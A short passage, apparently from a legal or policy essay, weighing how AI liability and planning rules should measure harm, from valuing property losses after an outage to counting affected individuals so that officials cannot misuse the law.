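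A court also has to value property losses, and after an event like the CrowdStrike outage it would first have to decide whether lost business counts. A duty to plan applies before any harm has happened, so a developer has to predict how many people a model might kill, how likely that is and whether the risk is "material".

Counts still leave less room for political misuse, but a count of people who have lost a vote, a home or a benefit would also have that advantage. A legislature worried about misuse could drop the illustrative clause's protection for institutions and keep the one for individuals. Officials would then need evidence about particular people, which a company could examine and dispute.
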